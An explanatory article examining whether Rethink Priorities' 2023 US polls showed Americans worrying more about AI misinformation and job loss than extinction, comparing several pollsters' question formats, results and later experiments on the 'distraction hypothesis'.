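# Did Rethink Priorities find that Americans worry more about AI misinformation than extinction?

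## What Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 and what it found

The US think tank Rethink Priorities published three studies of US opinion in 2023. None found that Americans worried more about misinformation and job loss from artificial intelligence (AI) than about AI wiping out humanity, despite a claim in circulation that its polls that year showed this. Its researchers asked people how much they worried about AI in general, how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, and whether they agreed with a public statement on that risk. They reported no question that compared misinformation or job loss with extinction. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), a press release of 28 September, covers all three studies.

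The claim bears on a dispute between two groups of researchers and campaigners. AI-ethics advocates give priority to near-term harms, meaning those that AI already causes or soon could, such as misinformation, job loss, bias and loss of privacy. AI-safety advocates give priority to preventing catastrophe or extinction from more advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations were within one group. But *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers and found both groups working on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

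Two public documents brought the dispute to a wide audience in 2023 and gave Rethink Priorities some of its questions. The first was the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 5 May, the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Critics objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024) that this exchange made the tension between the camps widely known. The letter does mention propaganda and the automation of jobs, in the same paragraph as loss of control over civilisation.

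The second document was the CAIS statement of 30 May, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), director Dan Hendrycks named misinformation among the immediate risks that also needed attention. People could sign either document without taking a view on which harm comes first.

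### The sample and the adjustment

Rethink Priorities recruited respondents for its two polls on Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members volunteer for online surveys and are not a random sample of the population. The first poll, on 14 April, drew 2,523 people, of whom 2,444 gave usable answers (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). The second, on 2 and 3 June, drew 2,503 people, of whom 2,407 gave usable answers (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*; these are the same two researchers, under their forum names). Both questionnaires had one attention check at the beginning and another towards the end, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed either. Before starting, respondents saw only the description "A survey about current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI could not seek the survey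 out.

People who volunteer for paid surveys are not representative of US adults, so the researchers used multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate the views of the whole adult population.

In the regression stage they modelled how each answer varied with a respondent's age, sex, race, education, household income, party and state, together with the state's Republican vote share in 2020. "Multilevel" means that the model pulls its estimate for a small group towards the estimates for similar groups, so that a handful of odd answers from, say, older graduates in Wyoming cannot settle the figure for all such people. Poststratification then puts the groups back together in their true proportions. The researchers took the number of adults in every combination of traits from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. They filled in party identification from a large election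 study. They then predicted the answer for each combination and averaged the predictions by size:

national estimate = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …) / (N₁ + N₂ + …)

Here N₁ is the number of adults with the first combination of traits, and p₁ is the predicted share of them who give the answer in question. As an invented example, suppose 30% of graduates and 20% of everyone else worry about AI, and graduates make up 60% of the sample but 35% of the country. The raw sample gives 26%. Weighting each group by its share of the country gives 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 20, or 23.5%.

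Weighting corrects imbalances only in the traits it uses. If 60-year-old Republicans who take surveys for money think differently about AI from otherwise identical ones who don't, the error remains. Elsey and Moss checked for one such error by reweighting the April answers by how often people used the internet. The results barely changed, and infrequent users were, if anything, more concerned about AI than frequent ones. The survey could not reach people who never go online, about 7% of US adults in 2021. Elsey and Moss also raised a concern that weighting cannot address. The topic was new to most respondents, so some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" that people gave only because they were asked.

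### April: worry, likelihood and the top cause of extinction

In April, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how much, in their daily lives, they worried about the negative effects of AI on their own life and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Respondents did not say which negative effects they had in mind, so we can't tell how many worried about misinformation, job loss or extinction. The researchers also did not ask about other worries, such as crime or the climate, and they point out that this leaves nothing to compare the figures with.

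Rethink Priorities asked about the likelihood of extinction separately because of a poll that had made news that month. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. After criticism of the questions that came before this one, YouGov repeated it on 7–11 April with 1,000 adult citizens and a different lead-in, and got 18% and 28%. The result was stable, but it was unclear what it measured. Elsey and Moss observed that a respondent might take "concerned" to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be if it happened, or how anxious the thought makes them. A person who thinks extinction by AI is far-fetched could still answer "very concerned" because the end of humanity would be very bad.

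In YouGov's own figures, too, concern does not simply follow probability. In the second poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. The poll also found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause. If concern simply followed probability, the second figure could not be lower, because "any cause" includes AI. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it.

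YouGov had also asked about likelihood on its own in that second poll, but without a time limit, so respondents may have had the very distant future in view. Elsey and Moss added limits of 10 and 50 years. Later in the questionnaire they used a forced choice, a question that lets respondents pick only one item from a list, to find out which cause of extinction people thought likeliest. With YouGov's figures the results make a wide range for a single month:

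| What respondents said about AI and human extinction, April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned about it | YouGov | 46% |
| At least somewhat likely, no time limit | YouGov | 44% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | Elsey and Moss | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | Elsey and Moss | 9% |
| AI is the likeliest single cause | Elsey and Moss | 4% |

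The last figure, 4% for AI, is the easiest to misuse. In the same forced choice, 42% picked nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid and 8% a pandemic. The climate change and asteroid shares come from a reader's comment under Rethink Priorities' post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of the researchers warned in reply that a question allowing only one pick doesn't show people's second choices. AI could be the runner-up in most people's minds and still score 4%. When YouGov had people rate nine causes one by one, AI came fifth for concern, ahead of asteroids.

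A later British study shows how the question format affects answers. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked about 1,500 adults in Great Britain to write down three likely causes of extinction without giving them a list, and an estimated 9% named AI. When YouGov let Britons choose up to three causes from a list in 2023, 17% chose AI. The gap probably understates the effect of providing a list, because YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each, while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three. Both surveys asked only about causes of extinction, so AI's low ranking in them doesn't show how worry about extinction compares with worry about misinformation.

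Elsey and Moss also tried to find out whether people were hiding their real views on extinction for fear of seeming either unhinged or naive. They asked respondents to guess what share of the public thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents held that view themselves. Some people may have been hiding their views, or they may just have guessed badly, and Elsey and Moss could not tell which.

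In April, 48% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, and 19% expected an even balance. A Monmouth University poll in January had found only 9% expecting more good. Two differences between the polls might explain the gap, though Elsey and Moss did not claim to know the reason. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind, and Elsey and Moss had offered more gradations of good and harm. Despite their low level of worry, an estimated 51% of people supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, with 25% opposed, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

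### June: the CAIS statement and the chance of extinction

Three days after the CAIS statement appeared, Rethink Priorities began asking the public about it. Jamie E and David_Moss estimate that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. They also asked whether people supported or opposed it, varying which question came first, and estimate that 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. Daily worry about AI had hardly changed since April, with 68% worrying only a little or not at all.

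The statement compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so a respondent can agree with it and still think misinformation is the worst thing about AI. The 59% agreement therefore doesn't show that the public puts extinction first. Rethink Priorities adds that agreement may not carry over to support for any particular policy.

Instead of using April's verbal scale, respondents now gave a percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. These figures can differ widely because a few high answers raise the mean. If ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 63 and 85, the most common answer would be 1, the median 15 (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers), and the mean 26. Changing the 85 to 35 would lower the mean to 21 but leave the other two figures the same. The real answers also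 had a long tail of high numbers, and an estimated 13% of people answered exactly zero.

"The average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction" and "the typical answer is 1%" both describe the June data accurately, but each is misleading on its own. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution. It also doubts that respondents had a firm grasp of what their percentages implied, and expects that the answers would shift with the wording. Its own numbers show some sign of this. It reports that in April an estimated 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely" (it doesn't specify the time limit). In June, when respondents were asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, only about one in eight answered zero. The later date must account for part of the drop, but people can also use "not at all likely" to describe a chance of 1% or 2%.

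### August: why some people disagreed

The third study, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published in August, examined the minority who rejected the statement. Researchers recruited 1,101 new respondents on Prolific and asked them whether they agreed and why, in their own words. Two researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could fall under several. The researchers did not weight the answers to match the population.

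Among people who disagreed, the most common theme was "other priorities", the view that other things mattered more, which appeared in 36% of their comments. "Not extinction", a plain denial that AI would wipe out humanity, appeared in 23.4%, and "not yet", the view that AI might become a threat later, in 21.6%. Some comments (7.9%) included both "other priorities" and "not yet". The 36% comes to about 123 people, or roughly one in nine of everyone who took the survey.

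The phrase "other priorities" is easy to misread. Respondents meant other problems facing the world, such as nuclear war and pandemics, which the statement itself had mentioned, and very often climate change, not other harms from AI. But a summary of the study on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, says many dissenters prioritized "other AI harms (bias, misuse, near-term risks)". It also presents the study as a guide to opinion among AI researchers and observers, although the respondents were ordinary members of an online panel. The wiki's description of the dissenters is very close to the circulating claim that Americans worry more about AI misinformation than extinction, and the study does not support it.

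A few comments do mention near-term harms. One person thought governments using AI against their own people were a greater danger than rogue AI. Another, who didn't see AI as a great threat at present, called AI ethics "definitely undervalued". But Rethink Priorities reported no theme for such remarks, so it gave no percentage for them. The researchers also caution that the reasons people gave may be after-the-fact rationalisations. They did not formally analyse comments from people who agreed with the statement, so there is no similar account of what the majority had in mind.

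### The passage closest to the claim

If the claim comes from the published studies, its source is probably a page near the end of the April report. There, Elsey and Moss compared how well three beliefs predicted daily worry about AI. They used multiple regression, which estimates how worry varies with one belief while the others stay fixed, and controlled for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. The belief that AI would do more harm than good was the strongest predictor, followed by the belief that it might cause extinction within 50 years, and then the belief that it would become more intelligent than people.

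Rethink Priorities suggested three possible reasons for this. General harms "such as job loss or broader societal impact" may be easier to picture than extinction, even for people who believe extinction might happen. People may also think more about losing a job because they feel they can do something about it. Finally, the question about good and harm may be a "catch-all" for every kind of concern about AI.

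The data do not show that Americans worry more about job loss than extinction, because no respondent rated job loss. In the passage, Rethink Priorities mentions job loss as an example of a harm people might have been thinking of, and does not mention misinformation. The result is also a correlation, and people may expect harm because they are already anxious.

The catch-all explanation weakens the reading most. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone will presumably also say that it will do more harm than good. When both answers are in the same regression, the general answer can account for much of that person's worry, leaving the extinction answer to account only for the rest. The general answer could therefore be the stronger predictor even if many of the worried respondents were thinking of extinction. To separate worry about extinction from worry about other harms, the researchers would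 have needed to ask about each harm by name, as other pollsters did.

The June questionnaire included three more questions about AI, which Jamie E and David_Moss left out of their report and described as "withheld for private analyses". They did not say what the questions were. Their appendix lists the importance of AI risk "as a policy issue" among the poll's subjects, and none of the published results is about that, so at least one of the three questions may have been. The questions could conceivably have included a comparison of harms, though nothing in the report suggests this. No later publication of the answers has come to light. They do not appear in Jamie E and David_Moss (2024), *Pulse 2024*, or in Jamie E and David_Moss (2025), *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, which includes no 2023 results except those on daily worry.

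## Polls that compared misinformation, job loss and extinction

Other pollsters asked about the harms of AI by name in at least four US polls in 2023, but only one poll is certain to have listed something like extinction alongside misinformation and job loss. In that poll, unemployment ranked well above an AI takeover, and misinformation ranked level with a takeover.

### The lists of 2023

The poll with an AI takeover on its list came from Public First (2023), a British polling and policy firm. It surveyed 2,052 US adults online between 8 and 19 March, just before the pause letter appeared. Respondents could pick up to three of "the most important potential risks from advanced AI":

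| Risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Increasing unemployment | 44% |
| More dangerous military robots | 34% |
| More misinformation and deception on the internet | 31% |
| An advanced AI tries to take over or destroy human civilisation | 30% |
| Biases built into the AI | 24% |
| Increasing economic inequality | 21% |
| Much higher electricity consumption | 15% |

A further 7% thought none of these was a risk, and 13% didn't know.

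In a sample of this size, chance can move each figure by about two points, so the order of misinformation and takeover is not meaningful. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) treat the two as equal in *What does the public think about AI?*, the firm's own report on the poll. In every age group under 65, slightly more people chose takeover than misinformation, and among those aged 18 to 24 the figures were 39% and 32%. Among people over 65, 22% chose takeover and 40% chose misinformation. Among graduates, 38% chose misinformation and 26% chose takeover, compared with 27% and 32% among everyone else.

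The takeover item is only a rough stand-in for extinction, because an AI that "tries" to take over might fail, or might succeed and leave people alive. Even so, this is the best evidence from 2023 on the circulating claim, and it supports only the part about job loss.

In August, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were about 15 possible uses of AI. Deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio) came first, with 60% very concerned, followed by political propaganda at 55%, loss of privacy at 54%, manipulation of behaviour at 53%, and surveillance states and the replacement of human jobs at 50% each. YouGov's account of the results does not mention extinction, which was probably not on the list. At least two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about every item, and concern about extinction has never come near that level in YouGov's polls. It was 46% in April.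 In November, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked 1,989 adults about AI ending the human race, and 18% gave the strongest answer and 25% the next strongest.

In the August list, 60% of respondents were very concerned about deepfakes, while 18% were very concerned about extinction when asked about it in the separate question. That gap is far too wide for sampling error to explain. But the two polls asked different people in different months, and the surrounding questions were different, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single list.

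The two July polls are harder to use. The Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll (2023) surveyed 2,068 registered voters online on 19 and 20 July and asked which of five possible risks from AI were real. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue updated until January 2024, 79% thought the spread of misinformation was a real risk and 75% thought massive fraud was. The catalogue does not list the other three risks. Unless one of them was extinction, the poll is not relevant to the claim. Even then, people can think a risk is real without worrying about it.

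YouGov ran the other July poll, of 1,001 voters, for the AI Policy Institute, a new group that campaigns for caution about AI. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reported both the poll and the group's founding. Of seven possible risks, voters were most concerned about "AI being used to hack your personal data", at 81%. AI Impacts also records answers on a "threat to the existence of the human race", with 24% extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned, but does not specify whether this was one of the seven risks or which answers make up the 81%. The matching figure for extinction is 43% if the 81% combines the top two answers and 76% if it combines the top three, so hacking ranks higher either way. Hacking is a near-term harm, but it is neither misinformation nor job loss.

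### A possible origin for the claim

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarized about 28 surveys in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). The page lists the risks most salient to the public as misinformation and deepfakes; automation; and surveillance, loss of privacy and hacking. It describes autonomous weapons, loss of control over AI and bias as less salient.

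This is very nearly the claim in circulation. The same page also mentions Rethink Priorities, whose polls were among the 28 and which AI Impacts cites by name for the level of support for a pause. A hurried reader, or a language model summarising several sources, could have credited the ranking to Rethink Priorities. This is a guess, as no source shows anyone making that mistake, and the claim could equally have come from the passage on job loss in Rethink Priorities' report on its April poll.

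The summary also adds less new evidence than its count of 28 surveys might imply. Its author warns that the page mostly does not justify its claims and refers readers to the catalogue. The catalogue includes the Harvard, AI Policy Institute and Public First polls, so citing the summary alongside them counts some of the same answers twice. Most of the 28 surveys asked about regulation, a pause, or general feelings about AI, and did not compare harms. A second review, *What does the public think about AI* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reached a similar view on automation. It covers surveys from several countries and calls job automation one of the most prominent perceived risks, though "not yet an overwhelming concern".

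### Has the order held since 2023?

YouGov's polls give the clearest answer because the company has repeated its questions. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026. Each person rated 10 randomly chosen items from a list of 15 possible results of AI. Extinction was not on the list, but YouGov asked everyone about it later in a separate question.

| Share very concerned | 2023 | 2026 |
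|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 60% | 63% |
| Political propaganda | 55% | 56% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% | 54% |
| Manipulation of behaviour | 53% | 53% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 50% | 52% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 50% | 45% |
| Worse mental health problems | 37% | 43% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% | 37% |
| End of the human race (separate question) | 18% | 18% |

The 2023 figures are from August, except the one for extinction, which was the same in April and November. The share of people who were at least somewhat concerned about extinction was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November and 45% in spring 2026, so concern had not risen despite three years of progress in AI.

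Concern about jobs had not risen either, and the fall from 50% to 45% is small enough to be chance. But more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States: 64% in 2026, up from 54% in an earlier YouGov poll in June 2023. Perhaps some people have got used to the idea, or expect others to lose their jobs, but we can't tell which from YouGov's questions.

Whether misinformation or job loss ranks higher is less settled than where extinction ranks. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported that misinformation had replaced unemployment at the top in Public First's next US poll. However, the firm had changed the question. In 2023 it asked which risks were most important; in 2024 it asked how familiar people were with each risk and then how worried they were about it. Unemployment came first for familiarity and misinformation for worry,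 so the new order may not reflect a change in opinion.

The broadest comparison is from October 2025. *Study Report*, written by Travis M. and published by the website Clearer Thinking, describes a survey of 403 people in the United States who rated 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss. Superintelligence came thirteenth. The survey defined it as an AI that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity", which is again related to extinction but not the same.

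With 403 respondents, the exact rankings are uncertain. Travis M. reports that the top three risks were reliably above the bottom twelve, so misinformation did rank above superintelligence. Job loss was in between, too close to the top three to distinguish reliably from them. Superintelligence still had an average rating above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). Only the possible suffering of AI systems averaged below 2.

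A survey with a better sample put job loss ahead of misinformation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,320 adults from a panel that the center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, recruited by random sampling rather than from volunteers. In June and July 2026, the center asked them what impact AI would have on several areas of life over the next ten years. Negative expectations were most common for personal privacy (69%), then children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of news and information online (51%). The survey covered 13 areas over two waves, but not human survival. It also asked what people expected, not how much they worried, which can change the ranking.

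### How the question changes the order

In March 2023, Public First asked people how worried they were about seven dangers to the world over the next fifty years, including war, climate change and AI. 56% were worried about AI and 43% about an asteroid strike. The poll then asked the same people which of the seven carried a real risk of a breakdown in civilisation. AI came last with 28%, just behind asteroids with 29%. Many people evidently worried about AI for reasons other than the end of civilisation, whereas asteroids are rarely a concern unless they are large enough to cause a catastrophe.

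One person can rank the same risks in several ways without being inconsistent. Suppose Ana thinks it 95% likely that AI will fill the internet with misinformation, and rates this 40 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (the worst possible outcome). She thinks extinction from AI is 5% likely and rates it 100.

| Question | Misinformation | Extinction | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it? | 95% | 5% | Misinformation |
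| How bad would it be? | 40 | 100 | Extinction |
| How concerned are you about it? | Very | Very | Neither |
| Likelihood × badness | 38 | 5 | Misinformation |

The last row is what economists call expected harm. It depends on where the scale stops, even though it looks like the fairest way to combine the other answers. Ana thinks misinformation is 19 times as likely as extinction (95 ÷ 5), so extinction has the greater expected harm if she considers it more than 19 times as bad. But she rated misinformation 40 and the scale stops at 100, so she could rate extinction only two and a half times as bad. If she thinks the death of everyone would be a thousand times worse than widespread misinformation, extinction scores 0.05 × 40,000, or 2,000, compared with 38 for misinformation.

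Suppose every American is like Ana. If a poll asks them to rate each item separately, 100% will say they are very concerned about misinformation and 100% will say the same about extinction. If it makes them choose one, and they go by what is likeliest, 100% will choose misinformation and nobody will choose extinction. A journalist could then truthfully report that no American considers extinction the top concern, even though nobody's opinion changed between the two polls. Public First's limit of three picks falls between these formats. Someone who thought all seven risks important had to leave out four, so the share who thought a takeover important was at least the 30% who chose it.

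Rating questions have their own weakness, which is that respondents can say they are very concerned about everything, and some nearly do. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who gave one item a high score tended to give the others high scores too (the average correlation between two items was 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match). This tendency raises or lowers all of a person's scores together, so it can't by itself make misinformation score higher than superintelligence, but it does make the differences between items small compared with the differences between people.

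The answer options also matter. YouGov's own question on extinction has two concerned answers and two unconcerned ones, and 46% chose a concerned answer in April 2023. The July poll for the AI Policy Institute offered "extremely", "very" and "somewhat" concerned against a single "not at all", and 76% chose one of the three concerned answers. The samples and the preceding questions also differed, so we can't attribute the whole 30-point difference to the answer options. Comparing the 76% with the 50% who were very concerned about jobs in YouGov's August poll could make it seem that Americans fear extinction more than unemployment, but the 76% includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned.

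Probability estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Public First offered six ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction within a hundred years, with 1% third from the bottom, and the median answer was 1%. Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage and got a median of 15%. Listing several tiny chances as options makes them seem like normal answers. AI Impacts concluded that views on extinction are very sensitive to framing and that people's true estimate must be much lower than 15%, since they consider several other dangers bigger. The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't quite follow, because a person who gives AI 15% may give nuclear war 30%.

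Concern also depends on whose loss the question is about. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 45% of respondents were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs, but only 14% of employed people were very concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it. Individual respondents showed the same pattern in the Clearer Thinking survey, where 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. A poll that asked about "your job" and "the human race" would therefore find a smaller gap between concern about job loss and extinction, or even no gap.

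All of these polls gave respondents a list of harms. Without a list, many respondents do not name any specific harm. When Fox News asked registered voters in May 2023 for their reactions to AI in their own words, the common answers that AI Impacts records were general: 16% called it frightening or dangerous, 11% disliked it, and 8% expressed concern or distrust. A list prompts people with such general unease to take positions on particular harms, but it can also omit a harm that matters to them. Travis M. notes that the pollution and water use of data centres became more prominent while the survey was under way, too late to include. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% within four months of 2026.

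Changing the wording had no clear effect in the Clearer Thinking survey. About half the respondents saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence closed with the possible end of all life on earth. Across the 16 concerns, people who read the longer texts gave ratings 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance.

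## Whether concern about one kind of harm displaces the other

When warnings of extinction from AI appeared in 2023, many AI-ethics advocates feared that they would draw concern away from near-term harms such as misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. A poll that ranks harms can't show whether the hypothesis is true, because the poll records opinion at only one moment. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that people who see warnings of extinction become less concerned about near-term harms than similar people who don't.

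*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes two opposite predictions from psychology. Under the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited mental and emotional resources, so anxiety about one threat crowds out concern about others. Under the "affect generalization" hypothesis, worry about one threat raises concern about others. Evidence from outside AI is mixed. In one study, *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate, which respondents still considered the bigger threat. But people had long worried about climate change by then, and opinions about AI may be easier to change.

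Even if attention is limited, someone who reads about extinction might otherwise have spent that time on something unrelated, such as football, rather than on biased algorithms.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 US respondents. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the US. All participants came from Prolific, the opt-in panel that Rethink Priorities had used in 2023, and nobody could take part twice. The researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They also preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to suit the results.

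The researchers assigned respondents to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about existential risks from AI. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Respondents then rated existential risks, near-term harms and benefits on up to three measures. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi decided after Study 1 that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about "likelihood", the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact", how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all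 three measures.

In Study 3, respondents rated near-term harms well above existential risks for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact. The ten-year limit probably contributed to the gap in likelihood, since Rethink Priorities' respondents in 2023 thought extinction was much less likely within 10 years than within 50.

Risks such as biased software scored about as high on impact as a catastrophe for humanity, though few people would say the two matter equally. The scale stopped at 10, which left little room to show how much worse a catastrophe would be. Benefits also scored about the same as both kinds of risk, which suggests that respondents took "significant" to mean simply "large".

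In a University of Zurich press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. That is a reasonable reading of the ratings, but none of the three questions was about how worried people were.

### What the headlines changed

The extinction headlines did affect people's views of existential risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of near-term harms. Hoes and Gilardi report seven estimates of that effect:

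| Rating of near-term harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

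P is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three P values (69 × 0.05 = 3.45) would have fallen below 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted the P values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

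Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant after adjustment. In Study 1, people who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing near-term harms too, as affect generalization would predict. The rise was smaller in Study 3 and could be due to chance.

The exception is Study 2, where the perceived impact of near-term harms fell by 0.42. The result missed the conventional threshold for significance by only 0.001, which is too little to justify ignoring it. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, although this one is only about 5% of the scale. Study 3 used the same question and found a rise of 0.11. The unadjusted P for that rise was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. Study 3 is therefore compatible with a small fall, but not with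 one as large as 0.42.

Differences in design, as well as chance, may explain why the two studies disagree. Half the respondents in Study 2 were British, and each person rated only one randomly chosen near-term harm, whereas in Study 3 everyone rated all of them. The fall might also reflect contrast, since someone who has just read five stories about the end of humanity may give biased hiring software a lower score for impact without caring any less about it. In the same study, the perceived likelihood of near-term harms rose, though not by enough to rule out chance.

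A defender of the distraction hypothesis could answer that relative concern is what matters. In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised the capability rating by 0.28 for existential risks and by 0.18 for near-term harms, so the gap narrowed by 0.1 points. If politicians divide their time according to what voters find most alarming, they could spend less of it on near-term harms even as concern about those harms rises. A ranking would test this better than ratings. The first two studies included a ranking, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

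### What five headlines can't test

Respondents read one set of headlines in one sitting, so the experiments can't show what months of such coverage would do, or whether the measured effects would last a week. The experiments also took place in 2024, when many respondents must already have seen the previous year's warnings. If those warnings had displaced some concern, the control group would have lost it too, and comparing the groups would not reveal the loss.

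More importantly, the experiments didn't reduce the amount of news participants saw about near-term harms. In a newspaper, a front-page story about extinction takes the place of another story, which might have been about facial recognition. Readers can't become concerned by a story they never see, even if it would have worried them. Legislators' time for hearings and foundations' budgets are limited in the same way.

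*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI systems as human, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with that argument, since a regulator may neglect a harm that the public still cares about.

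The claim that talk of existential risk distracts institutions needs separate evidence, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether its supporters have provided any. One version of their argument is that this talk increases hype and investment in AI, and that the hype draws attention away from present harms. The paper suggests that causation may run the other way, with ChatGPT attracting the interest and money, and the pace of development then making more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did increase investment, supporters would still have to show that the investment made present harms harder to address.

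### Rethink Priorities puts the two outlooks side by side

Rethink Priorities asked the public about both outlooks a year after the polls in the circulating claim, in the first wave of *Pulse*, its series of surveys about charitable causes. It surveyed 4,890 US adults from CloudResearch's opt-in panels between July and September 2024, and again used multilevel regression and poststratification. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports AI-safety work, funded the research.

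Respondents rated their agreement with three statements. They agreed most strongly that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity and that research, regulation or even a pause is needed. They also tended to agree that ethical problems, such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, should get more attention than speculative harms. They tended to disagree that developers should advance AI as fast as possible to gain its benefits.

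This is nearly the reverse of the ranking that the circulating claim attributes to Rethink Priorities, but the statements aren't fairly comparable. The danger statement included remedies, and regulating AI was already popular in 2023 with people who hardly worried about AI. Supporting the ethics statement meant accepting both that bias and privacy matter and that they matter more than speculative harms, so anyone who accepted only the first claim had a reason not to support it.

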